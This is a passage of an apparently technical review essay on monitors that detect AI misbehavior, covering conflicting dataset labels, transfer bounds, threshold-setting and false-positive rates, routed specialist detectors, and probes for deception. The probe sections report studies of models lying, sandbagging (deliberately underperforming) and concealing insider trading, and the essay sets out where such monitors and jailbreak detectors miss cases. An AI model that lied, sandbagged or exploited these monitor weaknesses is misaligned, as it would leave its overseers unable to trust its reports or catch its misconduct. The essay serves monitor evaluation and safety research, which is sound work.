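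The limit disappears if the builder specifies which definition applies. The detector can then correctly label the same transcript "bad" under A and "harmless" under B. The builder can do this with, for example, a written rule in the prompt, a separate output for each dataset, or a choice between two specialist detectors.

If two datasets differ only in how severe an action must be to count as misbehavior, one detector can serve both with a different threshold for each. Suppose dataset A counts everything that dataset B counts, plus some milder cases. The detector can give high scores to the cases both count, middling scores to the milder ones, and low scores to the rest. A threshold below the middling scores then reproduces A's labels, and one above them reproduces B's. This fails when each dataset counts something the other leaves out, for example if A counts unauthorized deletions but not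 insults and B does the opposite. No single ranking can match both, because deletions must rank above insults for A and below them for B.

Real datasets rarely contain the same inputs, which gives a pooled detector another way to fit conflicting labels. Because sources are easy to recognize, as Fomin found, the detector can apply A's rule to text in A's style and B's rule to text in B's. Training on conflicting labels therefore rewards a detector for recognizing its sources, even when each source contains a fair mix of good and bad examples.

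### A bound on what transfers

A theorem about moving a classifier from one dataset to another separates this problem from the one in the previous section. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the dataset that a classifier trained on the source, and the new one the target. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, they prove that for any classifier h in a given family,

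target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ D + λ

Here D measures the divergence between the inputs of the two datasets. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier in the family can achieve.

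To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error on the source and target. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of D, they disagree at most ½ D more often on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ D plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and target.

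Shortcuts and changes in the inputs affect D. Suppose one classifier labels an email harmless if it has a forwarding header, and another detects malice. The two nearly always agree on the researcher's original mixture of attacks and Enron emails, but they often disagree on email from another company, where harmless messages lack the header. Such a pair makes D large, so the bound allows a detector with almost no source error to do badly on the target.

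Conflicting labels affect λ. If two datasets contain the same inputs, D is zero, but λ is at least d because any classifier's two errors add up to at least d. For the 1,000 transcripts above, a detector that matches A perfectly has no source error and a target error of 20%. If the family includes such a detector, λ is exactly 20%, so the bound equals the detector's target error. A high λ can also mean that the family is too weak, as when a linear probe has to learn a rule that no weighted sum can express.

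A company that wants to predict whether a monitor will transfer can estimate the divergence from unlabeled transcripts. Ben-David and colleagues show how to compute a simpler version of it by training a classifier to tell source data from target data, which is much the same experiment as "Name That Dataset". But the company can't learn from unlabeled transcripts, however many it has, whether its policy agrees with the rule behind the training labels. Someone has to label examples under that policy. Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference in labeling to be small in practice. Their example is a spam filter that moves to a new user, which should work if users generally agree on what is spam. That expectation is reasonable for spam, but much less so for hate speech or deception.

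### How much hate speech definitions vary

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. For 23 datasets (17%), the creators reported no definition of hate speech. For 71 (53%), they adopted an earlier definition, and for 41 (30%), they wrote their own. Of the reported definitions, 60% name the basis for the hate, such as race or religion, and only 36% refer to intent.

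*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions from research papers, platform policies, official documents and two chatbots into 14 elements. Four elements appear in almost all of the definitions: some form of communication, a target, problematic content, and a characteristic of the target that motivates the attack. The definitions differ in the remaining elements, such as whether hate can be implicit, what exceptions apply, and whether the possible consequences matter. A detector that learned only the four shared elements would probably handle flagrant cases in most datasets, but the disputes are about stereotypes, irony and insults, which are common online.

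Fortuna and colleagues concluded that most public datasets in the field are incompatible. They compared the datasets' categories by averaging the word vectors of the posts in each one. Word vectors are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. Yin and Zubiaga report that, by this measure, hate speech in Davidson's dataset was far from hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's, but fairly close to hate speech in HatEval. Word vectors also reflect subject matter, so these distances depend on the tweets' topics as well as on how each dataset defines hate speech.

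Labels can even conflict with their own dataset's scheme. Jigsaw, a Google company, released a collection of Wikipedia comments for a competition. In its scheme, insults, obscenity, threats and identity hate are all supposed to be kinds of toxicity, but Fortuna and colleagues found 317 obscene comments and 301 insults that were not labeled "toxic".

Mismatched definitions also affect which detectors can be tested. *HateBench* (2025), a benchmark for hate speech detectors, excluded three open-source detectors. Two defined hate without referring to identity groups or without clearly saying what those groups were, and the third came with no definition. A low score for any of the three might only have shown that its developers meant something different by hate.

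### Do models follow the definition in their dataset's paper?

If detectors learned the definitions stated for their datasets, a builder could compare two definitions and predict whether a detector would transfer. Khurana and colleagues tested this on six English datasets. They broke each definition into aspects: which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups such as men or white people are included, how a post must refer to the group, and what the post might incite. They then fine-tuned two small language models on each dataset and tested them on HateCheck, a set of short, blunt sentences for diagnosing hate speech detectors. They relabeled these sentences to fit each definition and added cases about men and white people. Because the sentences are plain, the researchers expected an accuracy of about 80% or more on every aspect that a definition names.

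Most of the models failed to reflect at least some aspects of their dataset's definition of hate speech. Models trained on HateXplain missed most of the hateful sentences. The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus explicitly includes men as possible targets, but models trained on it did not recognize hate against men. The DGHS models did best, though they flagged attacks on white people, which their definition excludes.

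A search through the training data suggests why. In the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, only 120 of the 528 examples that mention men are labeled "hate", and annotators gave different labels to some nearly identical insults to men. In DGHS, 746 examples with the word "white" are labeled hateful and 394 are not, partly because many of the hateful ones assert white superiority. The models may have learned to use the word "white" as a shortcut for predicting hate. Khurana and colleagues present this search as a first step, since matching keywords can't establish what a model relies on.

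They also found that a model transferred no better to datasets with similar definitions than to datasets with dissimilar ones. The DGHS model recognized 95% of the hate speech in HateXplain even though the two definitions differ on dominant groups. This test counted only hateful posts, so it would not reveal false alarms on posts labeled harmless in HateXplain. Still, comparing two written definitions is a poor way to estimate d, because annotators may not apply the written rule and the examples may not cover it. To measure d, someone has to label the same examples under both rules.

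### When the labels for lies change on review

Hopkins and colleagues came close to doing this for lies. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples from open models in 12 settings that can lead a model to say something false. At first, they derived the labels from simple signals. In the sycophancy tests, for example, they counted a response as a lie if the model changed its answer after a hint about what the user believed. But a hint sometimes changes a model's answer at random, and they labeled those changes as sycophancy too.

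The researchers then had GPT-5 judge each candidate lie using the transcripts and background information about each test. About 25% of the labels changed, with the changes concentrated in sycophancy and in what the researchers call self-sycophancy, where 46% of the labels were unstable. In both categories, GPT-5 often labeled the behavior as not a lie.

The old and new labels amount to two definitions of misbehavior for the same transcripts. They disagree on d = 25% of transcripts, so a detector that sees only the transcript would be wrong at least 12.5% of the time, averaged over the two sets of labels. For self-sycophancy, where d = 46%, the minimum is 23%. Hopkins and colleagues trained their detectors on the new labels, so these minimums don't limit the reported scores, but they do show how much the ground truth in such a dataset depends on the labeling rule.

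Some of the changes corrected noise, and others came from a dispute about what counts as a lie. The page's main text defines self-sycophancy as judging a user's message differently when it is presented as the model's own, while the judge's rules define it as defending one's own earlier output against the evidence. A model that was harsher on its own messages would fit the first definition but not the second.

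The new labels are uncertain too. The researchers chose GPT-5 to label the data because it agreed best with a human annotator, but agreement ranged from 60% on games to 100% on sycophancy, with ten examples or fewer in each category. They write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels. Their detectors' poor transfer to new kinds of lie may therefore be partly due to labeling errors.

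### What each remedy loses

The easiest remedy is to map categories, using a table that translates one dataset's labels into another's. According to Jin and colleagues, this can work if every target category corresponds to one or more source categories, because a builder can then translate the labels and train as usual. If a target category has no counterpart, the mapping provides no labeled examples for it. For this case, Jin and colleagues train from the category names and unlabeled text. This avoids the labeling, but the categories are then defined only by what their names suggest.

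Even a complete table mapping one dataset's labels to another's translates only the category names. DGHS and HateXplain both have a category for hate, but any attack on men that DGHS labels "not hate" keeps that label after the mapping. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that handle text, images and other media, uses mapping only where the source labels are well defined and compatible. It relabels samples with missing, conflicting or overly broad labels with help from a language model.

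Relabeling everything is more thorough, and GuardZoo, which Mo and colleagues published in May 2026, is the most careful example here. They drew 32,460 conversations from nine datasets, including collections of chatbot requests, model replies and agent transcripts. They first combined similar categories from different datasets, such as WildGuardMix's "violence and physical harm" and BeaverTails' "violence, aiding and abetting", although the second name also seems to cover helping with someone else's offense. This left 19 categories, which they reduced to 15 by merging those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

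Mo and colleagues relabeled every conversation because translating the old labels directly would introduce "mismatch and noise". They asked three language models from different companies whether each conversation was unsafe and, if so, which of the 15 categories it violated. All three gave the same answers for 20,133 conversations, or 62%, and those labels became final. Trained annotators labeled the other 12,327, using strict definitions and examples from the original datasets.

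The three models were all applying the same 15 categories, so the remaining 38% shows how hard one shared definition is to apply, not how often the nine datasets conflict. The agreement requirement was also strict, because two models that both called a conversation unsafe counted as disagreeing if they differed on even one category, and 35% of the unsafe conversations in the finished dataset violate more than one.

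Relabeling gives the detector one consistent rule, but it discards the original builders' rules. A platform that needs Davidson's narrow notion of hate speech can't recover it from GuardZoo's combined category of hate speech, discrimination and harassment. The 20,133 automatic labels also include any mistakes that the three models share. *ProGuard* (2025) relabeled ten datasets with less effort, also using three models. It kept a label if at least two models agreed and discarded the example otherwise. People agreed with more than 90% of the labels in a sample of 300, but that check covered only the examples that were kept. Borderline cases, where definitions matter most, are the most likely to have been discarded, so a detector may look better on such data than it will in use.

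Some builders drop the categories and keep only "safe" and "unsafe". This removes disagreements about names, since a post is unsafe whether one calls it sexist or misogynistic. Disagreements about scope, severity, intent and what the annotator judges remain, and the merge can force a choice that the original labels left open. In the copy of Davidson's dataset that Khurana and colleagues used, 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech, 77.4% are merely offensive and 16.8% are neither. The unsafe share is therefore 83.2% if offensive tweets count as unsafe and 5.8% if they count as safe. A builder who pools several datasets has to make this choice for each one, and the finished labels don't show how it was made. The monitor's users also can't tell what kind of harm it has found.

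The remaining option is to keep the definitions separate but share the rest of the detector. Yin and Zubiaga describe a model that Waseem and colleagues trained in 2018 on two hate speech datasets. Most of the network was shared, but each dataset had its own final layers, so the model could apply each dataset's definition separately. It matched models trained on a single dataset and clearly outperformed a model trained on the merged data. Mo and colleagues' router with specialist models also keeps separate outputs, but for different kinds of harm under one set of definitions. It identified the kind of harm slightly more accurately than single models did.

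Separate outputs avoid the d/2 limit because the builder specifies which definition applies. Someone then has to choose the definition for each new transcript. This is easy on a platform with one written policy. But a company that monitors its agents mainly for misbehavior nobody has yet described has no label or output for it. The company could flag a transcript whenever any output fires, but that would adopt the broadest definition on every point and combine the false alarms from all the outputs.

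## How can the method of scoring decide which design wins?

The scoring method partly determines whether a set of specialist detectors does better than a single general monitor. The same detectors can win or lose on the same transcripts, depending on whether researchers merge the datasets before scoring and how they set the thresholds.

### One ranking or one per dataset

Suppose a detector gives these scores on two datasets.

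| Dataset | Harmless cases | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

Within each dataset, every bad case scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1.0 on both. Suppose the two are pooled, with each supplying half of the bad cases and half of the harmless ones. A random bad case and a random harmless case can then come from A and B in four equally likely combinations. The bad case scores higher in three of them, but lower when it comes from A and the harmless case comes from B. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75.

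Both figures are correct, but they apply to different uses. If a company can set a threshold for each source, say 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, the detector makes no errors. If it must use one threshold for both, the detector flags every harmless case in B at 0.25 and misses every bad case in A at 0.75.

Averaging the per-dataset results favors a collection of benchmark-specific detectors, because nobody checks whether a score of 0.6 from one detector means the same as a 0.6 from another. Pooling the datasets penalizes the collection when its detectors score on different scales, which a builder can sometimes fix. Guo, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment*, tested a factory-inspection detector whose AUROC averaged 0.978 across 15 product types but fell to 0.850 with the types mixed. Rescaling the scores for each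 type brought it back to 0.973.

Pooling can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose datasets A and B are the same size, but 90% of the cases in A are bad and only 10% of those in B are. A detector gives 0.9 to everything from A and 0.1 to everything from B. Within each dataset the scores are tied, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5. In the merged data, 81% of the pairs of bad and harmless cases have the bad case from A and the harmless one from B, which the detector ranks correctly. Another 18% are ties, and 1% are ranked wrongly. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although the detector only distinguishes one dataset from the other.

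Fomin had to pool the leave-one-dataset-out scores because 11 of the 17 datasets have only one label, so AUROC can't be computed for them separately. But the pooled predictions come from 17 separately trained probes, and differences in scale between the probes could lower the pooled AUROC even if each probe ranks the examples in its left-out dataset well. For a probe trained on sparse autoencoder features, Fomin reports a pooled AUROC of 0.838 and an average of 0.867 over the datasets that contain both classes. The two calculations used different datasets and slightly different settings, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop on left-out datasets comes from scale.

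### How false alarms add up

Suppose ten detectors each flag 1% of harmless cases. If their errors are independent, the probability that none of them flags a given harmless case is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the combined false-positive rate is 9.6%. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each detector can flag only about 0.1% of harmless cases.

Correlation between the detectors lowers their combined false alarm rate. If ten detectors each have a 1% rate and all raise false alarms on the same cases, the combined rate stays at 1%. If their false alarms never overlap, it is 10%. Independent detectors come close to that worst case, at about 9.6%. Real detectors probably overlap a good deal. In Natarajan and colleagues' study of deception probes, for example, the scores of six of the sixteen probes had a correlation of about 0.85. Running those six together would probably raise fewer false alarms than six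 independent detectors, but it would probably also catch fewer additional lies, because probes with similar scores tend to miss the same cases.

A builder can set the combined false-positive rate of ten specialized detectors without estimating the correlation between their errors. The builder runs all ten on the same harmless cases, counts the cases that at least one of them flags, and tightens the thresholds until that count meets the target. If a study instead allows each detector a 1% false-positive rate and the general monitor 1%, the ten detectors together can raise up to ten times as many false alarms as the monitor.

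Lowering the allowed false-positive rate can sharply reduce a detector's recall. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal computations on twelve families of jailbreaks. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama-3-8B, it caught 74% of attacks on average when the target false-positive rate was 5%, but only 17% when the target was 1%.

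### When misbehavior is rare

Suppose 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In a million transcripts, it catches 900 of the 1,000 bad ones and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million transcripts | Precision at 90% recall |
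|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

On a test set with equal numbers of bad and harmless cases, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in use, and researchers have to recalculate it for a realistic rate of misbehavior. Specialists look for even rarer events. If the 1,000 bad transcripts divide equally among ten kinds of misbehavior, a specialist with the same recall and false-positive rate catches 90 cases and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

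AUROC gives most of its weight to false-positive rates that no company would accept, so ranking detectors by it can favor the wrong one. On Llama-3-8B, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.938 for a plain logistic-regression probe. MTK also caught more attacks at a target false-positive rate of 5%, 74% compared with 68%. At a 1% target, however, the probe caught 42% and MTK caught 17%. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that use model internals on four models, and none caught more than 42% of attacks on average at the 1% target on any of them.

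A small change in the threshold can sharply change recall, as it did for SAA, a family of jailbreaks that add an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK's AUROC for this family was 0.942. MTK caught 11% of the attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%. Nearly all the attacks must have had similar scores that fell between those two thresholds, with roughly 6% of harmless prompts scoring higher.

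### What a router loses

A specialist's score on its own kind of misbehavior leaves out the cases that never reach it. If a router sends 90% of bad cases to the right specialist, which catches 95% of them, the system catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. A single model that catches 88% does better than this system, even though it scores seven points below the specialist. The router would have to send 92.6% of bad cases to the right specialist for the system to match the single model.

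This calculation assumes that the system misses every misrouted case. If the wrong specialist still catches 30% of them, recall rises to 88.5%, slightly above the single model's. Determining which design has higher recall requires testing the complete system, including the router.

Mo and colleagues tested several routers with the same five specialists. The system correctly classified conversations as safe or unsafe 71% to 80% of the time with four conventional routers, and 89% of the time with either of their two larger language-model routers. Measuring only the specialists would not have revealed this difference.

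Their router can also classify a conversation as safe and send it to no specialist. This saves computation, but the router must then detect every kind of misbehavior well enough to pass it on, so the specialists in effect depend on a general monitor.

Routing also reduces false alarms, because a specialist can flag a harmless case only if the router sends it one. If the router sends 10% of harmless cases to the specialists and they flag 3% of those, the system's false-positive rate is 0.3%. The builder can then loosen the specialists' thresholds to recover some recall. Comparing the example's 85.5% with 88% is therefore fair only if both systems flag the same share of harmless cases.

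### Choosing the specialist after the test

Suppose a researcher tests sixteen specialist detectors on a dataset of lies and reports the best score. That score is an upper limit on what anyone could achieve by choosing one of the sixteen for that dataset. A company may score lower, because it has to choose its detector before it knows which transcripts are lies.

Part of the best detector's score is luck. If all sixteen detectors guessed at random on a test with 50 lies and 50 honest statements, each AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best of sixteen independent results would average about 0.60. With 1,000 of each, the best would average about 0.52. A single general monitor doesn't get this advantage because it has only one score.

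Natarajan and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.721 across ten datasets for a probe chosen on separate validation data, and 0.797 when they picked the best probe for each dataset from its test results. To check whether the higher figure was luck, they split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested all the probes on the other. The same probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The advantage of the best probe is therefore partly real, but because both halves came from the same dataset, a company could choose a probe this way only if it already had labeled examples of the lies it wanted to catch.

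The choice of a random seed can have the same effect. Tehabsim and colleagues reran MTK with 50 seeds, which change the stored examples and other details. The seed in MTK's published settings ranked first by average AUROC on three of the four models and second on the other. They draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose those seeds. A single run can mislead. On Mistral, one of the models, MTK caught anywhere from none to all of the SAA attacks, depending on the seed.

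### Comparing at the same false-positive rate

A detector can also catch more attacks simply because its threshold is looser. Fomin compared PromptGuard 2, a small text classifier from Meta, with a probe tested on datasets left out of its training.

| Share caught | PromptGuard 2 | Probe, default threshold | Probe, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
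| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Injections in outside text | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |
| **False-positive rate** | 0.4% | 6.8% | 0.4% |

At its default threshold, the probe catches more than PromptGuard 2 in three of the four categories, but it also flags 17 times as many harmless prompts. When both are set to the same false-positive rate, PromptGuard 2 catches more in three of the four.

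To compare designs at a matched false-positive rate, a researcher picks a target, such as 1%, adjusts each complete system until it flags that share of the same harmless cases, and then compares recall. If one system outputs only yes or no and has no adjustable threshold, the researcher adjusts the others to match its false-positive rate.

Matching designs on the test data's harmless cases, as Fomin did, is enough to compare them under the same conditions. It doesn't predict how many false alarms a company will see, because the company has to set its threshold before new cases arrive. Choosing the threshold that gives the best result on the test labels is worse because it makes every design look better than it is. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. On BIPIA, a dataset of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, the best threshold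 gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) 17 points higher than the default threshold of 0.5, but finding it required BIPIA's labels. A set of specialists can gain more from this tuning than a single monitor because it has more thresholds to tune.

### Setting a threshold for a new source

Several studies from 2026 set a threshold on one source and measured false alarms on another. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, to set thresholds that should flag 5% of harmless prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, MTK flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the model. On WildChat, another such collection, the rate was above 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. MTK raised fewer false alarms when its threshold came from an equally small sample of ToxicChat, so the small number of Dolly prompts was not the main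 cause of the higher rates.

The loose thresholds had also made recall look better. On Llama-2, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks with the threshold from Dolly but 57.0% with one from ToxicChat.

Classifiers that judge images together with text have the same problem. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% rate gave average rates of 5.1% and 6.0% on the same benchmark's test set, but 19.5% and 17.4% on a different benchmark. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), the rate on a new dataset reached 79% in the worst case. A threshold can also become too strict. For one model in the first paper, the rate fell from 5.0% to 1.1% on the new benchmark, which usually means lower recall.

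Resetting the threshold on harmless cases from the new source is the most reliable remedy. It met the target in every configuration that *Unimodal Shortcuts* tested. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes from one language model to another and tested them on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that sound dangerous. A threshold set to flag 5% of another dataset's harmless prompts flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. When they instead set the threshold on half of XSTest's safe prompts, it flagged about 5% of the other half.

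Alpman and Altun point out that any detector, good or bad, will be near 5% after this adjustment. Recall shows which detector is better. At that rate, a class-mean probe like Sim and Park's caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts, while a fitted logistic regression caught 50.7%.

How many harmless cases does this take? *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a guarantee. If a threshold flags a share q of m independent harmless cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

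true false-positive rate ≤ q + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

With q = 5%, δ = 5% and 200 cases, the limit is 14.6%. With 1,000 cases it is 9.3%, and lowering it to 6% takes about 18,000. The formula is cautious because it holds for any detector and any threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues used a sharper calculation for 200 prompts and got a limit of about 9%. A simpler rule for very low targets is that if a threshold set in advance flags none of m new harmless cases, the true rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases.

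These guarantees apply only when later traffic resembles the cases that set the threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes detectors that monitor AI agents by comparing texts for similarity. For each of two models, the threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. Chance alone would rarely produce a rate above 1.6%.

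A company often has only unlabeled traffic from a new source. If just 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, the company can still set the threshold on that traffic, because a threshold that flags 1% of all transcripts will flag between 0.9% and 1.0% of the harmless ones. This doesn't work if misbehavior is common. If there is no traffic yet, the company can run a leave-one-dataset-out test on its existing sources and record the false-positive rate on each held-out source. The worst of those rates is a more sensible forecast than the target rate, though a new source could still be worse.

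### A protocol for a fair comparison

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting false-positive rates on realistic traffic and recall for each family of attacks. The steps below extend that advice to comparing specialist detectors with a general monitor.

1. Before testing, choose the definition of misbehavior and a total false-positive rate that the company could tolerate, such as 0.1%.
2. Give every design the same training data, and keep at least one whole source for the test.
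3. Choose the specialists, the router and any prompts on separate validation data. Label any result that depends on the test answers as an upper limit.
4. Set thresholds on harmless cases outside the test set. Do this once without any data from the new source and once with a sample of its harmless traffic, and report the false-positive rate that each threshold actually produces.
5. Score each design as a complete system, so that the router's mistakes and the specialists' combined false alarms count.
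6. Compare recall at the matched rate for each source and each kind of misbehavior, over several random seeds. Give the AUROC both pooled and per dataset, and calculate precision for a realistic rate of misbehavior.

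## Does a detector trained on some kinds of lie catch others?

The first lie detectors built on a language model's activations were trained to detect false statements rather than lies. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell recorded a model's activations on lists of true and false statements and trained a classifier, or probe, to tell the two apart. Natarajan and colleagues recount that Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on negated versions of the training statements, and the probes got them wrong. A probe that had learned to recognize truth would have reversed its classification when a statement was negated. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) points to a general cause. Because a model's activations have more dimensions than a small training set has examples, many directions separate the true statements from the false ones, and training may pick any of them.

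Truth is also the wrong target, because a model that repeats a common error isn't lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a probe on the intention to deceive, using the pairs of honest and deceptive instructions that Natarajan and colleagues later borrowed. The fact that follows each instruction is cut off before it becomes clear whether it is true, for example at "The blue whale is the", so the probe can't use the wording of the fact to tell honest from deceptive. The probe scores each word of a new reply and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold, which is set so that 1% of replies to everyday instructions are flagged.

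The probe transferred well to some realistic tests, with an AUROC above 0.96 when a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe in *Did you lie?* (2026) and could match that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual words, although the probe classifies a reply by its average score. With the threshold corrected, it caught 73.2% of lies. Other researchers found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect made-up content rather than deceit.

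### Sixteen probes for sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues ran this probe on ten datasets of deception, using a small open model, Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689, but the results varied widely. The AUROC was only 0.374 on one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say when asked neutrally. On those questions, the probe gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies more often than not. The researchers suspected that the datasets contained different kinds of deception and that each kind needed its own probe.

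Natarajan and colleagues first trained 2,000 probes to see which design choices mattered. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the list of facts 2.5%, and the choice of which words the probe reads 0.6%. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject. But a factor's share of the variance depends on how widely the researchers vary it. They used dozens of instruction pairs, ranging from white lies to impersonation, while every training set was a list of about 200 simple facts. The 2.5% is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a quite different kind of training data.

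They then trained a probe for each of the sixteen types of deception in their taxonomy. The best single probe raised the average AUROC only to 0.721, while choosing the best of the sixteen for each dataset raised it to 0.797. Most of the gain came from a few datasets.

| Test dataset | Default instructions | Best of the sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (the model is told to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
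| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

One example suggests why a specialized probe can help. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may react to a model departing from a role that calls for lying, and that the overt-lie probe responds more to whether the statement is correct.

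The 0.797 is an upper limit because the researchers picked each winner from the test results, yet it is still far below the near-perfect scores of probes trained on the test source. Shortcuts in the datasets may explain some of the gap, but it also shows that choosing a matching instruction is a weak substitute for examples of the lies themselves.

A fairer test of matching fixes the type of deception in advance. Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of the sixteen types and ran every probe on all of them. The matched probe ranked in the top three for its own type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the default probe in 12. Matching therefore helps somewhat, but not reliably. On several types, including evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the other probes also did well, so part of what the specialized probes detect is common to all of them.

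The probes' scores show the same overlap. Grouped by how their scores correlate, the sixteen probes fall into four groups. One contains the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, and another contains only the counterfeiting probe. This supports using perhaps four specialized detectors rather than sixteen.

Training a single probe on more varied data didn't help either. Cooney and colleagues trained one on Natarajan and colleagues' data and compared it with the original design on 31 models. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. The median was 0.84 for the original design and 0.81 for the new probe, with gains on some models and losses on others.

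### Training on half the kinds of lie

All of these probes were trained on stock facts that researchers had scripted for the model. Hopkins and colleagues suspected that this was why lie detectors transferred badly, so they trained theirs on lies that models had generated themselves under pressure. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer the question "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained each detector on about 5,000 examples from half of the lie categories and tested it on the other half.

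Training raised the detector's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the categories of lie it was trained on. On new categories it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same model prompted without training. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples, and further training didn't close the gap between trained and new categories. Training on several categories transferred no better than training on one.

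The limited transfer that occurred was between superficially similar lies. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, and both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie could barely detect sandbagging.

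Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one of their settings, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the correct option. The model then picks a starred wrong answer and explains it with a plausible argument that never mentions the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no access to the star's influence, the model is confabulating, and training can't teach it to report that influence. In line with this, untrained models did better when judging a transcript presented as someone else's than when answering for themselves.

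The second explanation is that some of the lies may be unplanned. A model that is unsure of an answer may drift toward the user's opinion, and a detector trained on such cases would learn the pattern of agreement. The unstable labels for sycophancy fit this explanation. The third explanation is that a prompt may change what a model believes. A model playing a company's press officer may, within the role, hold the company's view of a product recall. The label "lie" would then be wrong, and the detector would learn to spot a change of context.

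According to the last two explanations, the test is partly at fault, because it would mark a detector wrong for correctly classifying a reflex as not a lie. But they don't account for the weaker results on unfamiliar categories from the detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained, since those detectors scored 0.95 on the same sort of labels when the category was familiar.

Large prompted models did much better. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple question and no training, against 0.46 to 0.80 for Gemma 3 27B, depending on the type of lie and the prompt. Using a stronger model may therefore be an easier way to get a general lie detector than doing more training. But some of the settings included an instruction to lie, which makes the lie easy to detect for a model that sees the instruction. The labels also came from GPT-5, another prompted language model, and the two models may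 apply similar criteria for what counts as a lie. Hopkins and colleagues tried fine-tuning the larger model too, but its scores were already too high for the result to be informative.

### When the lie and the truth are the same sentence

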